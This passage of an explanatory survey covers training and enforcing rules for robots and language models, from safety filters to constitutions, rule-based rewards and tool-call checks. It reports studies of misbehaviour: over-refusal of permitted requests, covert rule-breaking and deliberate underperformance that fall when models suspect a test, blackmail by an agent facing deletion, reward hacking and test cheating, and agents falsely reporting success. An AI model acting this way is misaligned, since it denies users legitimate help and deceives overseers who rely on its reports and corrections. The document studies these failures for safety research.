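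The design of the penalty may have made things worse. The filter could slow the wheeled robot as well as turn it, and the penalty included any change the filter would have made to its speed. But the policy couldn't control the robot's speed, so it could avoid that part of the penalty only by staying away from places where the filter would have slowed the robot. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the policy controlled both speed and direction, so it could always make the correction itself.

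Neither study varied these features one at a time, so this explanation is an inference. It does fit the success of the fading filter, which kept the wheeled robot out of the obstacle long enough to find the goal.

A later test suggests that the penalty used by Yang and colleagues also has limits. Gadipudi and colleagues combined it with SAC and removed the filter after training. With one robot, at most 4% of episodes had a collision. With three robots that couldn't change velocity instantly, between 23% and 67% did. Three robots among four obstacles also reached few of their goals, even with the filter on. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that the penalty discourages a robot from approaching anything, and every route through a crowded space passes close to something. However, Yang and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, and their method might have done better with it.

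### A bound on the risk without the filter

The experiments so far do not guarantee that an agent will be safe without its filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proves such a guarantee for a method that penalises the agent when the filter intervenes. The method suits filters that rely on something available only in training, such as a planner too slow to use on the finished robot.

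The method needs a *backup policy*, which is safe from the starting state but need not be any good at the task. For a robot, it might simply brake. The method also needs an estimate Q̄(s, a) of the risk of ending up in an unsafe state if the agent takes action a and the backup then takes over. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The filter subtracts the risk of following the backup immediately from the risk of the proposal.
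3. If the difference is more than a threshold η, the backup takes control. Otherwise the agent carries out its proposal.
4. After an intervention, the training program records that the episode ended there with a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The real robot brakes safely, but the learning algorithm receives the same data as if the proposed action had been fatal. The agent can therefore learn to avoid dangerous proposals without carrying them out.

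Wagener and colleagues prove that the finished policy, running without the filter, satisfies

risk ≤ backup's estimated risk + (σ + η) / (1 − γ) + ε

Risk here is the discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state. The term σ allows for errors in the risk estimates. The last term, ε, is how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible return in the penalised version of the task.

The proof relies on the penalty for triggering the filter. A policy that triggers it gets a reward of −1 and nothing afterwards, when some other action would have led to a return of at least 0. A policy within ε of the best return can therefore trigger the filter with a discounted probability of at most ε. Until that happens, the policy behaves as it would with the filter on, so removing the filter adds at most ε to the risk.

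Suppose γ is 0.99, the backup's risk is 1%, σ is 0, η is 0.0001 and ε is 0.02. The bound is then 1% + 1% + 2% = 4%. Raising η to 0.001 increases the bound to 13%, because the formula multiplies η, the tolerance for each step, by 100.

The value of ε is the more serious difficulty. With γ = 0.99, returns can be as high as 100, so an ε of 0.02 means training has found an almost perfect policy. A policy whose return is just 1 point below the best possible has a bound above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The theorem is therefore compatible with the poor results of the informed shields in Snake. Those agents were also penalized for blocked actions, but there is no evidence that their returns came close to the best possible.

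The proof also requires the filter to allow at least one action in every state where it might intervene. The comparison with the backup ensures this, because the action with the lowest estimated risk is never riskier than the backup. Otherwise, an agent could collect rewards on the way to a state where no action is allowed and accept the −1 at the end.

One experiment suggests that this condition matters in practice. A simulated two-legged runner had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. One filter predicted the height only one action ahead. It prevented every violation in training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once the filter was removed. By the time the filter intervened, the runner probably had no acceptable action left, so the policy couldn't learn from the penalty which action to choose. Policies trained with filters that planned several steps ahead were consistently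 safe after the filters were removed.

### Copying the filter into the policy

With a penalty, the agent learns only about states it reaches during training, and fading the filter out means accepting some real violations. Gadipudi and colleagues avoid both problems by training the policy on made-up situations in which robots are about to collide with each other, a wall or an obstacle. Their program calculates how the filter would correct a simple controller heading for the goal, and trains the policy to choose the corrected action. No robot has to enter these situations, so training stays free of collisions. The policy also learns from the actions that the filter allowed in ordinary training.

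For robots that set their own velocity directly, the researchers prove that small copying errors don't build up. Suppose the delivery robot starts on the safe side of the boundary and sometimes approaches the lawn faster than the filter would allow, but by at most ν. Then it can never go more than ν/α past the boundary. With α = 0.5 and ν = 0.1 metres per second, that is 0.2 metres, so the robot stays off the lawn if the designers place the boundary more than 0.2 metres before the grass. The proof requires the error to stay within ν in every state the robot visits, which training can make likely but can't guarantee.

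In the tests, robots that observed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without a filter, including episodes with three robots and four obstacles. In that crowded setting, copying the filter by itself eliminated collisions, while learning only from the allowed actions left collisions in 8% of episodes. Adding the copying step to SAC cut its collision rate from 98.3% to zero.

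Without the filter, the robots were sometimes too cautious, and about 5–7% of them failed to reach their goals in tests with three robots and four obstacles. But 5% failed even with the filter, so removing it made little difference. The researchers also flew up to five small drones without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without touching anything.

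## Teaching rules to language models

Gadipudi and colleagues trained a robot's policy to copy a filter's corrections. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had earlier done something similar with a language model at Anthropic, but the model wrote the corrections itself, following a list of written principles. A language model can read a rule such as "keep off the grass", so developers can use the text directly to produce training examples or to grade answers. The designers of a delivery robot, which can't read the rule, have to turn it into a penalty, a mask or a filter.

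### Critique and revision

Constitutional AI starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which will assist with almost anything. The first stage has five steps:

1. The researchers give the model a prompt written to provoke a harmful answer. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. They pick one of 16 principles at random and ask the model to criticise its answer. The model points out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
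3. They ask the model to rewrite the answer, and it now advises against the idea.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have four revisions.
5. They train a second model on the prompts and the revised answers, leaving out the principles and the critiques.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model picks the one that better follows a given principle. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness to train a preference model, whose score is the reward for the new model. The finished model runs without the principles in its prompt.

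Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human judgements of harm. But the exact principles seem to have mattered little. Using more of them didn't improve harmlessness scores, and large models did almost as well when they revised their answers without critiquing them first. Many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally improvements. The model probably had a broad idea of harm already, and almost any of the principles prompted it to apply that idea. If so, the method may work less well for a rule the model couldn't have guessed.

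Too much training also produced a mild form of reward hacking. The model became harsh with users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

### Graders that check one feature at a time

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the grader to decide what counts as harm. To get more control, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI split their policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). When the model should refuse, for example, the ideal answer contains a short apology, a statement that the model can't help, and no criticism of the user.

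A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities joins the ordinary reward for helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is one of the grader's estimates and each w is its weight. To find the weights, the researchers generate answers of known quality and minimise the following loss over pairs of answers to the same prompt:

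max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

The loss is zero only if the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. If somebody asks how to break into a car, for example, the weights might be +2 for refusing, −2 for complying and −1.5 for judgemental language.

| Answer | Helpfulness reward | Rule reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 1 | 2 | 3 |
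| Refusal with a lecture | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Full instructions | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The helpfulness reward alone would favour the instructions. With the rule reward added, the lecture correctly ranks above the instructions, but by only 0.7. This leaves a loss of 0.3, so the fitting program would adjust the weights further.

Developers therefore don't have to guess the weights, as they would with an ordinary penalty. But the total is still a sum, so a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another. If the instructions had a helpfulness reward of 6, their total would be 4, compared with 3 for the polite refusal.

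The quality of the grader also matters. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest 43.8%. As in Constitutional AI, the rules guide the grading but are not in the finished model's prompt.

### Refusing too much

A delivery robot with too large a penalty stays at the depot. The equivalent for a language model is over-refusal, or turning down requests that the rules allow. When Mu and colleagues first trained a model on human safety labels, it refused every permitted request in their evaluation and got a perfect safety score. The labels included too few examples of bad refusals, so the reward model hadn't learned that a refusal could be wrong.

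They corrected the data and compared the result with rule-based rewards. Researchers who knew the policy well judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Answers free of unsafe content | Permitted requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained with rule-based rewards answered most of the refused requests, but it was less safe than the one trained on human labels. On unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automated check found disallowed content in about 4% of its answers, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human labels. A developer might accept the higher rate if the unsafe answers were rude jokes, but not if they were about weapons.

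The human labels also reflected the labellers' own assumptions. Some labellers preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries.

Better grading has not ended over-refusal, which *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes as a persistent failure of models trained for safety.

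### Training a model to reason from its rules

A model trained by either of these methods has to infer the rules from examples and scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the text itself to models that write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety policy in its prompt and have it answer, so that its reasoning refers to the policy.
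3. Discard the poor answers, using a reward model that can read the policy.
4. Remove the policy from the prompts, and train the model on the remaining reasoning and answers.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

After step 4, the model has to reason about a policy it can no longer read, so it learns the policy's content. In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded request for a way to take payments that the police can't trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

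| Method | What reads the rules during training | What earns reward | Rules at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | The model that revises answers and the model that compares them | Answers the preference model scores as helpful and harmless | Not in the prompt |
| Rule-Based Rewards | The grader | Helpful answers with the features the policy asks for | Not in the prompt |
| Deliberative alignment | The model that writes the examples and the reward model | Answers that follow the policy | Not in the prompt, but the model can recall them |

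OpenAI found that its o1 model, trained this way, resisted more attempts to trick it than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless requests. A model that can recall the limits of a rule has less reason to refuse requests just because they resemble violations.

A model that can recall a rule may still break it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used deliberative alignment to train small open models on examples of reasoning written by other models. The trained models still gave some unsafe answers, even after reinforcement learning. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had first produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. Training had changed how likely the models were to answer safely, but it didn't guarantee that they would.

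The unsafe answers also left the network in a state closer to the original, untrained model's. Pathmanathan and Huang used this at run time by generating eight answers and keeping the one that left the network in the state least like the original's. Across three safety tests, this cut the rate of successful attacks by 28% to 35%, but scores on maths and general knowledge fell by about 8% and 11%.

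The choice of examples did more harm. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 48% to 57% of its score on ordinary tasks, a drop that safety tests alone would not have shown.

### Rules against covert action

An agent has many chances to break a rule without telling anyone, whereas refusing a harmful question takes one decision. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied this kind of hidden violation in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. Since a good schemer would hide its goals, the researchers measured *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In one scenario, a model about to take a chemistry test reads in a document that it won't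 be deployed if it scores too well.

Researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason from a set of rules. The main rule forbade covert actions and strategic deception. Others required the model to share its reasoning and intentions with people, and to raise conflicts between its rules instead of settling them alone. The researchers then tested the models in 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that were very different from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

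This is a large improvement in unfamiliar settings, which are the hardest test of a trained-in rule, but about four covert actions remain in every 1,000 runs. The tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour, so ordinary use might produce fewer, but an agent that handles millions of tasks could still commit many. In another experiment, the researchers first trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and then taught it the rules. The model largely stopped pursuing the goal, but further attempts to provoke misbehaviour sometimes succeeded.

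A more serious problem is that the models often recognised the tests, mentioning in their chains of thought that somebody might be evaluating their alignment. The researchers found causal evidence that covert actions became rarer with this awareness and more common without it. Suppose a trained model acts covertly in 0.1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 3% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 90% of the time, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.39%, close to the figure for o3. If it never suspects a test in deployment, the rate there would be 3%, nearly eight times as high.

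Those conditional rates are invented, and the real gap may be much smaller. But the researchers say they can't rule out that awareness caused part of the improvement. The problem persists in newer models, since Fable 5.2 cheated much less in peralice's test when the prompt mentioned a benchmark.

### Developers' rule documents

Large developers now write long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and gives reasons for most of its guidance. OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on authority. It ranks instructions from OpenAI, the businesses that build on its models, and users, so that a model can decide which to follow when they conflict.

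*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses its constitution in three kinds of training. The model first trains on invented documents that discuss the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. It then trains on conversations in which Claude has rewritten the answers while consulting the relevant section of the constitution. Finally, it goes through reinforcement learning in a wide range of situations.

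The documents come first because a model learns facts better from them. When the same material was turned into questions and answers, the model recalled the constitution less accurately. Even a model trained on the documents may not fully apply the constitution to itself. Models as recent as Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. A coding agent that can't make the tests pass would have to report the failure instead of editing the tests. Rewarding the agent for passing tests would discourage such reports, because an honest failure would get no reward. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how well a model would learn it.

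Some academic methods can be used with different rules documents. *SpecAlign* (2026) generates separate training data for each of ten model specifications and measures how well the resulting models comply. *Self-CTRL* (2026) starts from the rules a model reports about itself, and trains both the reported rules and the behaviour to match each other. It uses several judges, who can disagree about a vague rule such as aiming to be "a good and respectful model", so the training favours precise rules. The match also improved for principles left out of training. But a model's behaviour can match its stated rules perfectly even when those rules are bad, so this method also needs a good document.

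### Reasons and examples

Developers with a rules document must still decide whether to train a model only on examples of compliance or on explanations too. Kutasov and colleagues compared the two approaches after Claude 4 models did badly in tests where they could achieve a goal by harmful means. In one test, an agent learns that an engineer plans to wipe it and is having an affair, which the agent can use for blackmail.

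The researchers first generated about 10,000 similar situations in which the model did nothing wrong, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and work within established rules. They removed those instructions before training. The model behaved well in both sets of answers, but in the second it also discussed why.

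In a third set, which contained no such situations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The table shows the average rate of harmful behaviour in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
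| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, while using about a twenty-eighth as much text. It also did better in a broader assessment of the model's behaviour, whereas training on situations like the tests mostly improved results on those tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can leave the developer worse off, because the tests no longer reveal a problem that is still there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

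This is good evidence that examples of compliance aren't enough, but weaker evidence that the reasons themselves made the difference, because the sets also varied in style and quality. When the researchers skipped the final step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, harmful behaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. The unrevised answers presumably gave reasons too, so including some reasons isn't enough either.

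Reasons may also help train the models that grade answers. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compared graders trained only on which answer people preferred with graders also trained on people's reasons. Training on preferences alone reduced the agreement between the graders' reasons and people's by 4% on familiar material and 7% on new material. Adding reasons to the training raised agreement by 12% on familiar material but only 1.4% on new material.

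Training that rewards good behaviour can also generalise if the training situations are realistic. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that OpenAI's training on beneficial traits improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

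### Rules a model has only read about

Developers can't demonstrate every rule in every situation, so one hope is that a model will apply rules it has read about in training documents but never practised. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this with an invented job, choosing crews for trading ships. A charter set out the rules for choosing a crew, and none of them depended on price. The models read up to a billion tokens about the job's fictional world before they trained on examples of the job.

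The training examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Models learned those five whether or not they had read documents about the charter. Reading the documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced the worked examples in the documents with descriptions. In a second test, which used an invented programming language, compliance with undemonstrated rules fell as the models trained on examples of the other rules.

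In a further experiment, the charter's choice of crew was also the cheapest in every training example, so the examples could have taught the model either to follow the charter or to minimise cost. After reading about the charter, the model followed it 90% of the time when the charter and cost later conflicted. Changing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice reduced compliance to 13%. In conversation, the model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so asking about its rules would not have revealed the change.

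Results from Anthropic and OpenAI also differ. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* studied similar documents, but according to Baines and colleagues, the documents' effects tended to disappear when the model was trained to reason. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic's reinforcement learning in this test rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged.

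### When the reward contradicts the rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether giving a model reasons for its rules makes it more likely to follow them when the reward favours breaking them. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. One gave no reasons. Another gave as the only reason that the constitution assigned the rules, and the third derived the other rules from the rule to favour American interests. They trained OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b on each constitution, using documents, examples and reinforcement learning.

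They then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 rounds, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%, while the models with constitutions did so for 60%. After 120 rounds there was little difference between them. The type of reason made little difference at any stage. Even the delay didn't come from the rule against harm, since a model that had never learned that rule was about as slow to change as those that had.

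The models could still recall their rules. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because an improvised knife was "just a small weapon". This was true of only 34% of the original model's harmful answers. Putting the constitution back in the prompt didn't restore the refusals, which suggests that the problem was weak motivation to follow the rules more than poor recall of them.

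Training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks had similar results. The models with constitutions still learned to cheat, but on simpler written tasks they cheated about half as often as the original model. The constitution therefore still had some influence on behaviour outside what the reward encouraged.

These findings seem to contradict the evidence for teaching reasons. Khursheed and colleagues cite *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret them. But the experiments tested different things. Kutasov and colleagues varied whether the model worked through the ethics of a case, which all three models in the Khursheed study had practised. Those three models differed only in the justification they were given for the rules, and American interests have little to do with cheating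 on a test. The study also used one small model and trained it only once on each constitution. Its clearest result is that none of the constitutions kept the model from breaking the rules once it was rewarded for doing so. Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that this kind of weakness is built into alignment training. The training program scores recorded episodes. Suppose one sales agent always discloses a product's faults and another does so only when somebody might check. They get the same score when a check is possible, but the second may score higher when it isn't, by closing the deal. The paper adds that a reward makes honesty one more quantity to trade off against the value of the deal, which a norm of honesty would exclude as a reason for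 hiding the fault. Demonstrations don't solve the problem, because they contain no evidence about what to do when nobody will notice.

The argument is right that scores alone can't distinguish the two agents where they behave alike, but the further claim that training cannot instil a norm is too strong. Several policies can earn the same score, and which one a model learns also depends on what it has read and how it generalises. For example, the models trained to give advice behaved better as agents in situations that their training had never scored. The paper's proposed solution is to enforce norms through a mechanism that is separate from the training reward and that the model can't alter.

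## Enforcing rules around language models at run time

Businesses already use software that can enforce a rule on a language model regardless of its training. Suppose a shop's customer service agent may refund up to $100 without approval. The developers can write that limit in the prompt, but this works only if the model follows it. They can also use a classifier to monitor the conversation, check each tool call before it runs, or restrict the account the agent uses.

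### From the prompt to the payment system

Models can ignore even a clear instruction. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) asked three models where particular functions were defined in 16 software projects. One version of the prompt included a rule to name only files the model had opened, and to say it didn't know if it couldn't find the answer. Qwen3.5-397B broke the rule in 96% of runs and Gemma-4-31B in 87%, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B broke it in 45%. Many of the larger models' answers were correct, so they were probably recalling the projects from training instead of opening the files.

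A classifier reads the customer's message, the model's reply or both, and estimates whether they break a rule. It could stop a reply that promises $180, but it might also miss such a reply or stop a harmless one that mentions a refund.

A check on tool calls examines the action instead of the conversation. Even if the model promises a refund, no money moves until the refund call passes the check.

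Permissions limit what the agent's account can do. If the payment system rejects any refund above $100 from that account, the limit holds even if the check has a bug or the agent finds another way to reach the payment system. Leaving a tool off the agent's list works like an action mask.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer who paid $240 for an order asks for $180 back, and the model proposes this call:

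refund(order = 4417, amount = 180)

At this point the call is only text. A rule engine, an ordinary program with the shop's rules written into it, then takes over:

1. It confirms that this agent may use the refund tool for this customer.
2. It checks that order 4417 exists and belongs to the customer, and that the amount is positive and no more than the customer paid.
3. It adds the amount to any earlier refunds on the order and compares the total with the limit.
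4. The total is $180, so the engine holds the call, asks a manager to approve it, and tells the model that the refund is waiting.
5. If the manager agrees, the shop's payment system checks the permissions again, pays the refund and records it.

Without the sum in step 3, the agent could pay $90 twice. The model can use the message in step 4 to offer the customer $100 now or explain the delay.

In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) tested similar checks in a working business application. With the checks on, the agent completed 23 of 25 tasks and took no unsafe actions. It completed only 17 with several of them off. Specific error messages helped the model correct its mistakes, and without them it retried blindly or reported success when nothing had happened. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the system's own developers ran the trials, and there were only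 25.

Two of the failures that occurred without the full checks would also be hard to catch with a refund limit. In both, the agent changed the wrong record, but the user had permission to change it and the request was valid in form. Similarly, a $60 refund to the wrong Mr Smith would pass every check on amount and permission. Sohail and Haider's system handles such cases by asking the user which record they mean and having them confirm the action.

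Developers also have to decide how much authority the agent starts with. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas et al., 2026), a framework for testing AI advice in industrial plants, distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, the shop's agent could only recommend a refund. At the next, it could prepare one for a person to approve, and at the highest, it could pay refunds within fixed limits. A proposal that exceeds the agent's authority fails the test, however useful it would have been, and the model can't gain authority by arguing that it needs more. It can refer the decision to a person without losing marks.

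### Rules about the order of calls

Some rules concern sequences of calls. Elkoussy and Perez write these in temporal logic, the kind of language that Alshiekh and colleagues used for the hot-water tank. Two rules for the shop might be:

(¬refund) W check_order

G(refund → F send_receipt)

The first rule means that the agent makes no refund until it has checked the order (¬ means "not" and W is a form of "until"). An engine can enforce this by blocking any refund that comes before the check. The second rule means that every refund is eventually followed by a receipt (G means "always" and F means "eventually"). No single call can break this rule, because the receipt could still come later, so a program can check it only when the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez enforce rules of the first kind while the agent runs and check the rest afterwards.

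They score each finished run by the rules it kept:

compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules) / (weight of all rules)

Rules about the overall order of calls have a weight of 4, rules about how often the agent uses a tool 3, and rules about a call's exact arguments 1. If a task had one rule of each kind and the agent broke only the order rule, its compliance would be 1 − 4/8 = 0.5.

The tasks were procedures of up to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools, modelled on common work such as processing every record in a list. The prompt always described the procedure. Seven models attempted the tasks in three settings, with 360 runs per model in each:

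- With *no enforcement*, the program only scored the finished run.
- With *warnings*, it blocked a call that broke a rule and told the model why. If the model immediately repeated exactly the same call, the program let it through.
- With *firm blocking*, it never let the call through, and it ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

The table gives compliance, followed by the percentage of runs with the right final answer.

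| Model | No enforcement | Warnings | Firm blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 / 32.5% | 0.72 / 30.0% | 0.62 / 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 / 50.8% | 0.96 / 91.1% | 0.88 / 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 / 43.3% | 0.83 / 40.3% | 0.80 / 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 / 55.6% | 0.87 / 78.6% | 0.53 / 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 / 98.9% | 0.90 / 84.2% | 0.94 / 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 / 94.4% | 0.82 / 71.1% | 0.74 / 64.4% |
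| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 / 82.8% | 0.89 / 76.7% | 0.72 / 59.7% |
| Average | 0.76 / 65.5% | 0.85 / 67.4% | 0.75 / 52.4% |

Warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models. Average task success rose slightly, but only because two models improved greatly. The other five got fewer answers right, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate fell by 23 percentage points. Without enforcement, it had reached the right answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order, so it evidently had ways to get the answer that the rules didn't allow.

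Firm blocking lowered task success for all seven models. It also lowered compliance for three, even though it never lets a forbidden call through, because ending a run early leaves required steps undone and the score counts those as violations too. For example, if the engine stops the shop's agent after a refund but before the receipt, the agent has broken the receipt rule.

Most of the damage from firm blocking probably comes from ending runs, because both kinds of enforcement blocked the same calls at first. Models overrode only about 2% of warnings, so the option to override can't easily explain the gap between the two kinds. But about 70% of the warnings went to Gemma-4-26B, so that figure is a poor guide to the other models.

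In real work, stopping halfway can do harm. Elkoussy and Perez warn that it may leave a system in an inconsistent state, for example with the money refunded but the order still marked as paid. They have no general account of when enforcement will help or hurt a model.

### Training a model on the same rules

Elkoussy and Perez then used the compliance score as half of the reward for training a small model, Qwen3-4B. The correct answer and similarity to a model solution made up a quarter each. They trained it on 300 short tasks, most of which needed three to seven calls. Nothing blocked the model's calls during training or in the tests.

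| Test | Compliance before → after | Right answers before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar procedures, new numbers | 0.56 → 0.85 | 4.8% → 67.5% |
| Unfamiliar procedures | 0.63 → 0.80 | 7.7% → 46.2% |
| Familiar procedures, unfamiliar tool names | 0.65 → 0.77 | 23.1% → 61.5% |
| Full benchmark | 0.56 → 0.78 | 13.4% → 57.2% |

The gains on unfamiliar procedures and tool names suggest that the model learned something general about following procedures. On the full benchmark, it also cut its calls per task from about 50 to 9. Before training, it had often cycled through its tools without making progress, breaking the rules on their order.

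Training didn't help on every task. On one kind with nested loops, accuracy fell from 86% to 14%, though this test had only seven examples. The untrained model's short runs had happened to pass, while the trained model attempted the whole procedure and failed.

This is the closest language-model counterpart to the experiments with robots and filters, but it doesn't cover all four combinations of training and deployment. No model trained with the rules enforced, so the seven large models' runs with warnings and firm blocking are cases of "off then on". We therefore can't tell how much of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss came from adding the rules late and how much came from the rules themselves, which would have ruled out its shortcuts even if it had trained with them.

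Training Qwen3-4B doesn't test internalisation as the drone experiment did, either, because the model learned from a reward and never had a filter to remove. The results show how well training alone can teach these rules, but not whether it works better than enforcement, because Qwen3-4B is far smaller than the seven models that ran with enforcement. Right answers also earned reward directly, so some of the rise in task success may have nothing to do with the rules.

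The most useful missing test is the trained model with enforcement on. In Neufeld's smaller Pac-Man experiment, that combination gave the best results.

Language models also have an advantage over the robots, because they can read why the program blocked a call and try something else. This may be why warnings helped Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash so much.

### Classifiers on questions and answers

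Some rules concern what a model tells people, so there is no tool call to check. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic guards against requests for dangerous information, such as help with weapons. The developers write a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Language models use the list to generate many examples, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's input and the other checks the model's output as it is generated, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

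In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of attempts to get restricted information with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. At that rate, a million similar conversations would include about 3,800 extra refusals, most of them presumably of harmless requests. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

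The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses an *exchange classifier* that evaluates the answer together with the question. Without the question, a list of quantities and temperatures might look like a recipe.

Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so the new system works in two stages. First, a linear probe, a classifier that needs very little compute, screens each exchange using numbers the model already computed while writing its answer. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the second stage, which combines the probe with a larger classifier. Suppose the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the second uses 50, and 2% of exchanges reach it. The average is then 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2 units per exchange, compared with 50 if the larger classifier read everything.

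The actual system used one-fortieth as much computing as a single exchange classifier. In its first week, it refused 0.05% of production traffic. We can't compare its blocking rate directly with the earlier system's 95%, because the researchers mainly measured how many serious weaknesses testers found per thousand queries. By that measure, the newer system did better than the three others they tested, including their own version of the earlier design.

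This is good performance for a classifier that has to judge content, and its low rate of false refusals makes it practical. But a classifier that stops 95% of attempts still lets through one in 20, while a correctly programmed refund limit blocks every refund above the limit.

### What a machine can check

The refund limit is easy to enforce because all the information needed to check it is in the call or the shop's records. A program can add the requested amount to earlier refunds and apply the limit the same way every time, before any money moves. Rules about access are similarly easy to enforce. Developers can stop a coding agent from tampering with its tests by making the test files read-only, without needing a program that can recognize cheating.

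Even with code, a program can enforce only some rules at run time. It can check which files an agent changed and whether the tests pass, but not whether the repair is good.

A rule such as "be honest with customers" is hard for a program to check. If the agent writes that a parcel left on Monday, the program has to recognise the claim, find the right delivery record and compare the two. If the agent describes a kettle as "very reliable", people may disagree about whether that is a lie. Tone depends even more on context, because a joke that suits one customer may offend another.

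Developers can sometimes turn part of such a rule into something a program can check. In the tests on software projects, Elkoussy and Perez had a program check whether every file and function named in an answer appeared in a file that the model had opened. This catches some invented answers, but it also passes "I don't know", which names no files or functions. The program passed 20.9% of the answers, while a second language model that judged whether the evidence supported each answer approved 6.4%.

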